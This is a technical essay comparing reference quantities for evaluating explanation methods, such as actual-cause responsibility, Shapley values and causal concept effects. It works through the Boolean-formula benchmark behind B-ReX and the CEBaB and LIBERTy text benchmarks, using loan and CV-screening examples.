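A feature is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if changing that feature alone would have changed the outcome. None of the three features passes this test. Without the guarantor, the income and the record would still have been enough, and without the income or the record, the guarantor would still have been enough. The but-for effects are therefore (0, 0, 0), so by this test the loan has no cause. The test can fail this way whenever an applicant has more than the rule requires.

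### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of *actual causality* handles such cases. Its latest version, from 2015, is called the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) gives its three conditions for calling a set of variable values an actual cause of an outcome.

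1. The values and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the values would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

For the loan, no single feature meets the second condition. Removing the guarantor along with either the income or the record prevents the loan, but removing the income and the record doesn't, because the guarantor remains. So the causes are the pairs {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, and every feature is part of at least one.

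The *degree of responsibility* turns this into a number, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that have to change before the outcome depends on the feature in question. For the guarantor, k is 1, because removing the income makes the loan depend on the guarantor. For the income and the record, k is also 1, because removing the guarantor makes the loan depend on both. All three features therefore have a responsibility of 1/2. A but-for cause has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1, and a feature that is part of no cause has a responsibility of 0. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, motivate the measure with children throwing rocks at a bottle. If two rocks hit it at the same moment, each child's responsibility is 1/2, and if a hundred do, it is 1/100.

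The fraction 1/(k + 1) is a convention. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) allows any function that starts at 1 for k = 0 and declines towards 0. Its alternatives include 1/2ᵏ and a step function that gives 0 to everything except but-for causes. If a stricter bank requires a guarantor and at least one of three documents, and an applicant has all four, the guarantor has k = 0 and each document has k = 2. The usual fraction gives the guarantor 1 and each document 1/3, so the guarantor has 50% of the total responsibility. With 1/2ᵏ it has 57%, and with the step function it has 100%.

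Harder and colleagues also list axioms that any reasonable importance measure should satisfy, such as that a variable with no effect on the function's output gets zero importance. They average responsibility over all possible inputs and prove that the result satisfies the axioms whichever of these functions they use. Several measures built on Shapley values also satisfy the axioms, so a benchmark designer can't choose a quantity from the axioms alone.

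Even the definition of k varies. An applicant with a guarantor and a clean record but no steady income is the input (1, 0, 1). Chockler and colleagues require only that the outcome be the same after all k changes. If we remove the guarantor and add an income, the bank still approves the loan, but approval now depends on the record. The record therefore has k = 2 and a responsibility of 1/3. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) also requires that no subset of the k changes alter the outcome. Removing the guarantor alone would lose this applicant the loan, so the record's responsibility is 0. The stricter version seems better here, because a clean record without an income did nothing for the applicant. Still, the two papers give different values for "degree of responsibility", (1, 0, 1/3) and (1, 0,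 0), even though the formula is fully known and has only three variables.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value needs a baseline to compare the input with. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, we can add the features one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and credit the one that turns the refusal into an approval. The guarantor gets the credit in the four orders where it comes first or second. When it comes last, the income and the record have already secured the loan, so the later of those two gets the credit. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for the income and the record.

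The Shapley values change with the baseline. If a fair coin decides each missing feature, they are (5/24, 2/24, 2/24), which reduces the guarantor's share from 67% to 56%. If the baseline applicant has a guarantor and nothing else, all three values are 0, because the bank would approve that applicant too. When the missing features come from real data, the designer also has to choose between interventional and conditional values. *XAI-Units* (2025), a software package for testing attribution methods, provides no ground-truth attributions for general Boolean formulae because its developers had difficulty defining a baseline for them.

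### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl also defined two probabilities that separate the ways in which a feature can matter. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would have disappeared without the feature, among cases where both were present. The *probability of sufficiency*, which Bjøru and colleagues use to build their explanations, is the chance that adding the feature would have produced the outcome, among cases where both were absent. In symbols,

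PN = P(f = 0 under do(x = 0), given x = 1 and f = 1)

PS = P(f = 1 under do(x = 1), given x = 0 and f = 0).

Suppose that half of all applicants have each feature, independently of the others. Everyone with a guarantor gets a loan, but three quarters of them lack a steady income, a clean record or both, and would have been refused without the guarantor. The guarantor's PN is therefore 3/4. Successful applicants with a steady income fall into three equally common groups: those who also have only a guarantor, only a clean record, or both. Only the group with a clean record and no guarantor needed the income, so the PN of income is 1/3. The PN of a clean record is also 1/3, by the same reasoning. The probability of sufficiency is 1 for the guarantor and 1/2 for each of the other features.

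These numbers depend on the population as well as the mechanism. If 90% of applicants have a steady income and 90% have a clean record, the PN of the guarantor falls to 0.19 and that of income rises to 0.47, so the order reverses even though the bank's rule is the same. For one applicant whose features are all known, there is no uncertainty to average over, so PN becomes the but-for test, which gives 0.

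Bjøru and colleagues describe earlier work that defined the ideal explanation as the smallest set of features that is necessary and sufficient. That work found large differences between XAI methods in practice. Researchers who study text often choose average or individual concept effects instead.

### The cost of measuring a different quantity

| Quantity for the loan | Guarantor | Income | Record |
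|---|---|---|---|
| But-for effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, all-false baseline | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value, coin-flip baseline | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Probability of necessity (features present in half of cases) | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of sufficiency (same population) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If a benchmark uses responsibility as its reference, a method that reports perfect Shapley values will lose points. The size of the loss depends on the comparison function. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a symmetrical relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares two lists of shares, p and q, with their average m:

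JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here p = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) for the Shapley values, and q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the responsibilities after scaling them to sum to 1. The average is m = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and so

KL(p‖m) = ⅔ ln(4/3) + ⅓ ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057

KL(q‖m) = ⅓ ln(2/3) + ⅔ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.057.

The divergence is therefore about 0.057 nats (0.082 bits), out of a possible 0.69 nats (1 bit). The Shapley values are calculated correctly, and a benchmark that used them as its reference would assign the same divergence of 0.057 nats to a perfect responsibility score. Changing to the coin-flip baseline reduces the divergence to 0.025 nats.

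### The dispute over "True OR True"

The benchmark by Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues builds on *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020), a project that grew out of work on detecting fraud in company records (University of Würzburg, *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Tritscher and colleagues trained neural networks on simple Boolean functions and tested eight explanation methods. Many failed on XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. On functions that were easier to explain, the methods performed worse as the functions became more complex. The published data (University of Würzburg, *XAI Evaluation Datasets*) contain each of the 4,096 combinations of 12 Boolean features once, with a list of the relevant features for each row.

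The dispute is about which features belong on that list. According to Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, the older benchmark counts a feature as relevant if it decides the value of its parent node, the operation it feeds into directly. In "True AND False", only the False is relevant. In "True OR True", neither input is relevant, because changing either one alone doesn't affect the result. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both inputs still matter to the classification. They also object to yes-or-no labels, to scoring only the top few features, and to using a handful of hand-written formulae, which could bias the results.

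Both sides agree on what the formula does. The older rule is a but-for test applied at the parent node, so it has the usual trouble with an outcome that has two sufficient causes. It also appears to depend on how the formula is written. In the loan formula with all inputs true, the income and the record each decide the AND, so the rule as described would count them as relevant and leave out the guarantor. But the same formula can be written as (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃), where each input's parent node is "True OR True" and nothing is relevant. Responsibility doesn't have this problem because, as Chockler and colleagues point out, it depends only on the function, not on how it is written. This is an advantage for a reference quantity because a trained network has no written formula inside it.

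### How the Boolean benchmark works

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compute exact responsibilities for *read-once* formulae, in which each variable appears only once. Their algorithm treats the formula as a tree, goes through it twice, and takes time proportional to the formula's length. Chockler and colleagues had already described a linear-time method for these formulae.

1. Going up from the inputs, it records for each operation the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse its result.
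2. Going down from the output, it keeps a running count of the other changes needed before the output depends on the current branch. If reversing an operation requires reversing both of its branches, each branch adds the other's cost to its count. At an input, the responsibility is 1/(1 + count).

For the loan, reversing the AND takes one change, because removing either the income or the record is enough. Reversing the OR takes two, one for the guarantor and one for the AND. On the way down, the guarantor's count is 1, the number of changes needed to reverse the AND. The AND's count is also 1, the number needed to reverse the guarantor, and the income and the record get the same count. All three inputs therefore get 1/2. For other formulae, the researchers go through the whole truth table, which doubles in size with each extra variable.

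They then generated 10 random formulae for each size from 3 to 10 variables. One family was monotonic, with only AND and OR, so making an input true could never make the output false. The other also included NOT and XOR. They trained a separate network for each formula, with 12 inputs and six layers of 20 units, until it classified every row correctly. The inputs that a formula didn't use were distractors. They ran the explanation methods on all 4,096 rows. For a new method called B-ReX, they used their own implementation, and for the rest they used the default settings of Captum, a standard software library.

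| Average divergence from the responsibilities (lower is better) | Non-monotonic, 3 variables | Non-monotonic, 10 variables | Monotonic, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.021 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| DeepLift | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.072 |
| Saliency | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| Shapley values | 0.139 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.206 |
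| Input×Gradient | 0.319 | 0.342 | 0.487 |

B-ReX had the lowest divergence at every size in both families. At 10 variables its divergence was 0.072 ± 0.012, so its lead over Integrated Gradients is probably not due to chance, although it rests on only 10 formulae. The lead shrinks as the formulae grow. Between 3 and 10 variables, B-ReX's divergence more than tripled, while Saliency's (which uses the size of the gradient) hardly changed.

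The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 0.057 nats from the loan. It also doesn't explain how negative attributions were converted into shares, although the treatment of signs can affect a method's score, as in BackX.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also repeated the older test, which counts how often a method's top features exactly match the relevant ones. On plain AND, OR and XOR, B-ReX scored at least 0.986 and no other method exceeded 0.96. But on (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄), Saliency scored 0.774 and DeepLift 0.734, while B-ReX scored 0.638. On a chain that alternates XOR and AND, B-ReX's score fell from 0.754 with 3 variables to 0.384 with 10, which was still the best result at that size.

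### A reference that matches one of the methods

B-ReX adapts ReX, a method for explaining image classifiers, and it works as follows.

1. It divides the inputs into blocks.
2. For each block, it masks combinations of the other blocks to find the smallest set that makes the classification depend on this one.
3. It gives every input in the block a score of 1/(1 + the size of that set), or 0 if no such set exists.
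4. It divides each block that has a positive score into smaller blocks and repeats the search, examining the more responsible inputs more closely.

B-ReX approximates the degree of responsibility, which the benchmark computes exactly and uses as its reference. With unlimited computation, a method of this type could bring its divergence close to zero, but a Shapley method couldn't, because even exact Shapley values would differ from the reference, as they do in the loan example. B-ReX's divergence of 0.072 is therefore mostly approximation error, while the 0.269 for Shapley values also includes the difference between Shapley values and responsibility.

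Part of the 0.269 error clearly comes from estimation. KernelSHAP and the tool listed as "Shapley values" estimate the same kind of quantity, yet in the older test on plain AND they scored 0.068 and 0.880. A gap that large must come from how the two tools estimate or from their settings. The benchmark could easily have separated estimation error from the difference between Shapley values and responsibilities. With an all-false baseline, every value the Shapley formula needs is in the truth table, which has only 4,096 rows. Comparing the exact Shapley values with the responsibilities would show how much of the 0.269 would remain without estimation error.

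B-ReX still approximates responsibility better than the other methods do, and someone who wants responsibilities should prefer it on formulae like these. But the abstract's broader claim, that B-ReX is superior to other black-box tools, needs a separate argument that responsibility is what an explanation ought to report. The older test provides a limited check, because its answer key doesn't come from responsibility. B-ReX wins most of that test too, which suggests that its advantage isn't entirely due to the choice of answer key, but its loss to Saliency shows that this choice can change the ranking.

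### Formula or network

A comparison also needs every method to explain the same object, and the paper doesn't establish that its methods did. It states that the white-box methods, which need access to a network's internals, ran on the trained networks, but it is less clear about B-ReX. One sentence describes running each explainer "on a model for each random formula", which suggests that B-ReX ran on the networks too. But B-ReX masks inputs by setting them to "Unassigned", and the researchers used a three-valued logic for formulae with unassigned variables, where "True OR Unassigned" is True and "True AND Unassigned" is Unassigned. A network trained only on true and false values has no defined response to a third value, and the paper doesn't explain how the network would receive one.

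Responsibility is a valid reference for both the formula and a network that gets all 4,096 rows right, because it depends only on what happens when inputs switch between true and false, and the two respond identically to every such switch. Gradients, however, depend on the network's behaviour between those values. The functions x and x² agree at 0 and 1, but their slopes at 0 are 1 and 0. Two networks with the same perfect truth table can therefore have different gradients, and a gradient method that reports them accurately will get different scores. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues acknowledge that a network's gradient may not faithfully represent the Boolean function. In a benchmark of fidelity to the model, part of a gradient method's divergence from the reference may correctly describe the network.

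If B-ReX did query the formulae, it avoided this problem but may have another, because masking a variable can give a different result from switching its value. The expression "x OR NOT x" is always true, so x has no responsibility for the result. But when x is unassigned, the three-valued logic returns Unassigned, which makes x appear to matter.

### The case for responsibility and its limits

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that responsibility rests on a formal theory of causation, gives precise values and handles cases like "True OR True". They also argue that Shapley values don't suit XOR, because making an input true can raise or lower the output depending on the other input, which makes the estimates sensitive to sampling. The problem may be worse than they suggest, because even exact Shapley values can be zero for inputs that the output depends on. For "True XOR True" with an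 all-false baseline, adding either input first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other brings it back to 0. Each input contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so the exact Shapley values are (0, 0). Yet switching either input alone would change the output, so both have a responsibility of 1. A defender of Shapley values could reasonably reply that the output is the same as at the baseline, so there is no difference to divide up, but this doesn't help somebody who wants to know which inputs the output depends on.

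Shapley values do better than responsibility in the loan example. The guarantor alone would have been enough for approval, while the income also needed the record. Shapley values reflect this difference and give the guarantor four times as much credit as each of the others, but responsibility treats all three alike.

The appeal to actual causality is weaker than it looks, because the benchmark uses only part of the theory. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing her gender alone or her credit alone wouldn't have helped, so neither is a but-for cause. But Alice didn't fail a credit check, because the bank never ran one on her. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition can use this fact if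 the causal model includes a variable for failing the check. If we hold it fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the actual cause and her credit isn't.

Judged only by its inputs and output, this bank lends to applicants who are male and have good credit. Alice is not male and does not have good credit, so each factor has a responsibility of 1/2. Urbaniak and colleagues criticise SHAP for giving this same even split. The causal model that Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use for a classifier contains only its inputs and output. Their algorithm for formulae also represents the operations in between, but it counts changes only to the inputs. Their reference would therefore be the same for this bank and for one that checked everybody's credit, even though the two work differently internally.

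Urbaniak and colleagues propose a measure that still holds some variables fixed, but averages over many ways of doing so instead of searching for one that works. It ranks Alice's gender above her credit. This measure also depends on its designer, who has to choose the weights for the average.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only Boolean formulae and assumes that the inputs don't affect one another. They say this assumption may be wrong for ordinary tabular data and could make results inaccurate. It matters less for a question about the model than for one about a loan applicant, whose income may affect their repayment record.

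The remaining limit is computation. No efficient method is known for computing exact responsibility for general formulae, and a hardness result by Chockler and colleagues makes one unlikely. Harder and colleagues timed a related measure, which averages a modified form of responsibility over all inputs, on standard test circuits. The computation took under 4 seconds with 26 variables and 51 minutes with 45, and it hadn't finished after an hour with 156. Ibrahim and colleagues checked causes in models with more than 4,000 variables in under 5 seconds, but their method needs the model's equations and tests one proposed cause at a time. Checking only whether a feature's responsibility is at least 1/2 or 1/3 takes much less computation, as Chockler and colleagues point out, because a program then has to try changing no more than one or two other features.

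## Measuring the effects of concepts in text

A Boolean input can be changed on its own, but changing an applicant's gender in a cover letter may require several edits. Gender may show in a first name, a pronoun or the mention of a women's football team, and it may also have influenced other facts in the letter, such as the applicant's education. To measure how a concept affects a model's output, a benchmark's designer therefore needs a complete second text and has to decide how it should differ from the first.

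### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that most of this work uses. They start from a structural causal model in which concepts and noise together produce the input:

X = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε)

For a street photograph, the concepts might be cars, bicycles and the time of day, and ε is everything else that affects the picture. The *causal concept effect* (CaCE) of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

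CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The effect of changing a concept's value from c to c′ is the model's average output if every input had the value c′, minus its average output if every input had the value c. If the model returns a probability for each of several classes, the effect is a list with one number per class.

Goyal and colleagues use pictures of coloured bars to show why the intervention matters. They trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar didn't change the prediction, so the CaCE of colour was zero. TCAV, which finds the direction inside a network that separates examples with a concept from examples without it, still gave colour an importance of 1.0, probably because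 colour and class were strongly correlated.

An average can hide effects that cancel out. If changing applicants from female to male raises a hiring model's score by 0.2 for half of them and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the CaCE of gender is zero, although gender affects everybody's score. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, introduced an individual version, ICaCE, for explaining the output on one actual text x:

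ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x)

Here ε is the value the noise took when x was generated. For a real text, recovering ε in the abduction step is hard because the noise includes the writer's style, mood and circumstances, which nobody has recorded.

### What else changes with a concept

Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. A CV shows how much depends on this assumption. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote down a set of equations for job applicants, two of which are

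education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

with each result rounded to the nearest level. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate) and experience from 0 (2–5 years) to 2 (11–25 years). Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men.

One example is a white woman (race = 2) aged 33–44 (age = 1), with noise of 0.1 for education and 0.5 for experience. Her education is 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Her experience is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3, which also rounds to 1, or 6–10 years. Under do(gender = 1), with the same noise, her counterfactual CV describes a man with a master's degree (1.7, which rounds to 2) and 11–25 years of experience (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.6, which also rounds to 2).

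A screening model that uses only the education line would give this man a higher score, so gender has a total effect on its output but no direct effect. The earlier scoring example made the same distinction. Toker and colleagues measure the total effect, so a method that correctly reports that the model doesn't use gender directly loses points on their benchmark.

### CEBaB and human-written edits

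CEBaB, the dataset by Abraham and colleagues, was the first large benchmark of this type with natural text. They began with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite each one as if one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and everything else the same. For example, a worker might take a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and change it to say the lobster is terrible. This gave 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled each text for every aspect, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the change the editor was asked to make.

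The reference is the difference between a model's outputs on the original and the edited review. For a BERT model trained to predict star ratings, changing bad service to good service raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, while the human ratings rose by 0.98. An explanation of the model should give an effect near 1.42, even though that overstates how much service matters to diners.

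Abraham and colleagues score a method by the average distance between this reference and the effect the method predicts. They use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and the straight-line (L2) distance depends on both.

A simple baseline called Approx did best overall in a comparison with six published methods. To estimate how the model's output would change if the food were bad, Approx looks for another real review with bad food and otherwise the same aspect labels, runs the model on it, and subtracts the output for the original review. Only two of the published methods, INLP and S-Learner, matched Approx on any distance measure. INLP erases a concept from the model's internal representation, and S-Learner fits a simple stand-in for the model to the concept labels.

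The comparison wasn't quite even, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. Approx and S-Learner receive the direction of the change and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV and some of the others receive neither. A method can hardly predict which way the rating will move without information on whether the food became good or bad. The result still reflects poorly on methods that researchers had been using to explain models, because Approx just finds a similar review, which requires no theory of how the model works.

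### How LIBERTy generates its references

A crowdworker who rewrites a restaurant review has to guess what its author would have written if the meal had been different. Toker and colleagues avoid this guesswork by generating the original text themselves, so they have a record of all the noise behind it. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Draw values for the concepts from the equations, and store the noise.
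2. Choose a *persona*, a few facts about an invented person, and a *template*, an outline of how the text should proceed. For CVs, the templates come from real personal statements.
3. Give GPT-4o the concept values, the persona and the template, and let it write the text at temperature zero, a setting at which it always picks the most probable next word.
4. For the counterfactual, change one concept and recompute everything that depends on it with the stored noise. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.
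5. Run the model under study on both texts. The difference between its outputs is the reference ICaCE.

Temperature zero matters because random word choices would add noise that nobody could hold fixed between the two texts. But with this setting alone, GPT-4o would write the same bland text for everyone with the same concept values. The personas and templates restore some variety without interfering with the counterfactual, because they are part of the recorded noise.

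| Dataset | Text | Prediction | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Three levels of quality | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words. Toker and colleagues explain five models on each dataset. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without training them on the task. These models are older, but that matters little for comparing explanation methods.

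The eight methods belong to four families. In the first, another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edits the text to change the concept, and the explained model runs on the edited text. Five *matching* methods search existing texts for the most similar ones that have the new concept value. LEACE erases a concept from the model's internal representation, much as INLP does. ConceptSHAP gives each concept a Shapley value, and Toker and colleagues use it only to rank concepts over a whole dataset.

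Recording the noise doesn't guarantee that the two texts differ only as intended. One published pair changes an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium, but the second version also adds that the applicant led teams and improved brand visibility. A screening model could react to the leadership experience rather than the applicant's background. The benchmark still counts this as an effect of socioeconomic status, because it treats GPT-4o as the equation that turns concepts into text, and GPT-4o added the leadership experience when it generated the second version.

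GPT-4o may also leave some concepts out of the text. Annotators could find or infer all of the concept values in the disease posts, but only 84.7% of those in the CVs. If GPT-4o leaves a changed value out of both versions of a text, the explained model can respond only to incidental changes in wording.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

One of LIBERTy's two comparison functions, *error distance* (ED), averages the three distances from CEBaB for each text and concept change, and then averages the results over the dataset. A lower ED is better, and zero is perfect.

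*Order-faithfulness* (OF) requires only that an explanation rank effects correctly, scoring one change higher than another if and only if the first has the higher true effect. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a necessary condition in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, and Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) have since adopted it for models of time series in *TimeSAE*. Toker and colleagues measure it for two changes to the same text. They take the difference between the two reference effects and the difference between the explanation's two effects, then compute the share of classes on which these differences have the same sign.

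For example, suppose a screening model gives probabilities for "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended", and two changes to a CV have these effects:

master's degree: (−0.30, −0.10, +0.40)

volunteering: (−0.05, −0.05, +0.10)

The difference between them is (−0.25, −0.05, +0.30). If an explanation reports every effect ten times too large, its difference is (−2.5, −0.5, +3.0). The three signs are the same, so its OF is a perfect 1, even though it puts the effect of the master's degree on one probability at +4.0, which is impossible. For the master's degree, the L2 distance is nine times the length of the true effect, 9 × 0.51 ≈ 4.59. The norm difference is also 4.59, and the cosine distance is 0 because the direction is right. The ED is the average of the three, 3.06.

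OF suits methods whose scores have no natural unit, and readers who only want to know what mattered most. However, it can penalise tiny errors heavily. If two changes raise the chance of "recommended" by 0.101 and 0.100, a method that reports 0.100 and 0.101 is almost exactly right but gets no credit for that class. OF penalises this as heavily as swapping the largest effect with the smallest.

### What the methods scored

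| Method | ED (lower is better) | OF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities (ConVecs) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a pre-trained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals generated by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
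| LEACE (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Random signs would agree with the reference half the time, so an explanation with no information about the model should have an OF of about 0.5. By this standard, the generated counterfactuals and LEACE rank effects no better than chance.

The LEACE figures come from one dataset and three models, because erasing a concept makes sense for a symptom, which can be absent, but not for age or gender. On the same dataset and models, the fine-tuned matcher averages 0.29 on ED and 0.79 on OF, and the generated counterfactuals average 0.59 and 0.47. LEACE is still last, but only slightly behind the generated counterfactuals.

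A method that receives the direction of each change can easily beat 0.5 without estimating the sizes of effects. Suppose every change to a CV either helps or hurts the applicant's chance of the top rating, and half of all pairs combine a helpful change with a harmful one. A rule that uses only direction orders those pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the top-rating class. The fine-tuned matcher's OF on the CVs is 0.72. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the 0.72 also covers the other two classes, but including this baseline would have shown how much of the matcher's score reflects the sizes of effects.

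Scores far below 0.5 are harder to interpret. For Llama-3.1 on disease detection, the generated counterfactuals have an OF of 0.10, and guessing would almost never score that low over hundreds of texts. One possible reason is ties. If two edits both leave the model's output unchanged, the explanation's difference is zero, so it has no sign to compare, and the definition doesn't specify how to count such cases.

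Toker and colleagues also rank the concepts in each dataset by overall importance and compare the ranking with the true one. The fine-tuned matcher orders between 78% and 88% of concept pairs correctly, averaged over models. ConceptSHAP orders between 33% and 45% correctly, which is no better than a random ordering.

### Why generated counterfactuals won on one benchmark and lost on the other

Gat and colleagues had tested the same two families of methods on CEBaB and found the opposite. Measured with the same three distances, their generated counterfactuals had average errors between 0.28 and 0.32, while matching methods had errors between 0.52 and 0.70, including 0.66 for choosing a match at random.

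Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different ways the two benchmarks obtain their references. A crowdworker who edits a review changes only a few words. A language model given the same instruction does much the same, so its output resembles the reference. They conclude that a benchmark with human-written counterfactuals measures how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it estimates causal effects.

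One of Gat and colleagues' results supports this. Their best generator was a small T5 model, which beat the much larger ChatGPT after training on CEBaB's own human edits. Part of what it learned must have been how these crowdworkers rewrite reviews. Gat and colleagues saw similar patterns in a second dataset they built, on political stance. Those patterns add little independent support, because GPT-4 wrote the reference edits and a prompted language model's edits would resemble them.

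Editing is harder on LIBERTy because Gemini's instructions name the concepts that the target concept influences but don't include the equations or the noise. To produce the right counterfactual for the woman with the bachelor's degree, Gemini would have to guess that the corresponding man has a master's degree and more than ten years of experience. Matching is easier because the candidate texts come from the same process, so a set of men's CVs already reflects the usual link between gender and education.

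However, this can't be the whole explanation, because the generated counterfactuals did worst on disease detection, with an ED of 0.67 and an OF of 0.36. In that dataset, only two of the seven symptoms influence another symptom. For the other five, the correct counterfactual changes one symptom and leaves the rest alone, which is the type of edit that language models handled well on CEBaB.

The choice of prompt explains only a little of the gap between the method and the fine-tuned matcher. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs and state that the one naming both influences and consequences worked best, so they used it everywhere. But in their table, a prompt labelled "Fix All" does better on both measures, with an ED of 0.54 and an OF of 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the prompt they chose. Using "Fix All" would have improved the method's score slightly and still left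 it far behind the matcher.

The criticism of CEBaB, that its references favour methods that produce similar texts, could also apply to LIBERTy, whose references may favour matching. GPT-4o wrote both the reference counterfactuals and all the texts that a matching method can choose from, but Gemini wrote the edits. If an explained model responds to differences in style between GPT-4o and Gemini, the edits score lower for reasons unrelated to the concept.

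Replacing a review with its human-edited version is an intervention, and the resulting change in the model's output is a causal effect, so the conclusion that human edits don't measure causal effects also goes too far. However, crowdworkers can't guarantee that the edit is what the same diner would have written after a different meal. A careful minimal edit is the right comparison for measuring how the model responds to the words about food with the rest of the review unchanged. If the question is how the output would differ had the restaurant served worse food, the edit may leave out other changes, such as a more irritable remark about the waiter.

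The reversal also exposes a gap in a theoretical argument for generated counterfactuals. Gat and colleagues prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while methods based only on observed correlations can fail. Their proof requires the approximations to give the right prediction on average. Gemini's edits evidently don't meet that condition on LIBERTy, where their OF is 0.49. The theorem provides no way to check the condition without the true counterfactuals.

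### Does the winner resemble the models it explains?

The best matching method measures similarity with a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned to predict the label, such as the quality of a CV. One of the five explained models is also a DeBERTa fine-tuned for this task. The method's ED is 0.16 for this model and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which suggests that the method benefits when the explained model resembles its encoder. The published scores are therefore more informative when averaged separately for models that were fine-tuned and those that were not.

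| Method | ED, three fine-tuned models | ED, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Matching with a sentence encoder | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactuals generated by Gemini | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The fine-tuned matcher leads by 0.13 on the fine-tuned models and by 0.04 on the other two. A shared architecture can't be the only reason for the larger lead, because the matcher also does well on T5 (0.27), which has a different architecture but was trained on the same labels. For GPT-4o on the CVs, the matcher has a worse error distance than Gemini's edits (0.50 versus 0.43), although its OF is still better.

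This kind of advantage is legitimate, because an encoder that groups texts the same way as the model should find better matches for that model, and the resulting explanation is closer to what the model does. But the overall average of 0.34 depends on the choice of models, since three of the five learned the same task as the matcher. The last column is more relevant to explaining a general-purpose language model, and the methods are much closer together there.

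A result from CEBaB makes the success of LIBERTy's matcher more puzzling. Gat and colleagues tested a sentence encoder fine-tuned to predict star ratings, and its error was 0.66, the same as for random matches. A plausible reason is that an encoder trained on ratings places reviews with the same rating close together, so the bad-food review most similar to a four-star original is probably another four-star review. The model's output then hardly changes, and the method underestimates the effect of the food. The same problem should affect LIBERTy's matcher. Toker and colleagues attribute its success to representations they consider better suited to the task, but this doesn't explain why a similar approach failed on restaurant reviews.

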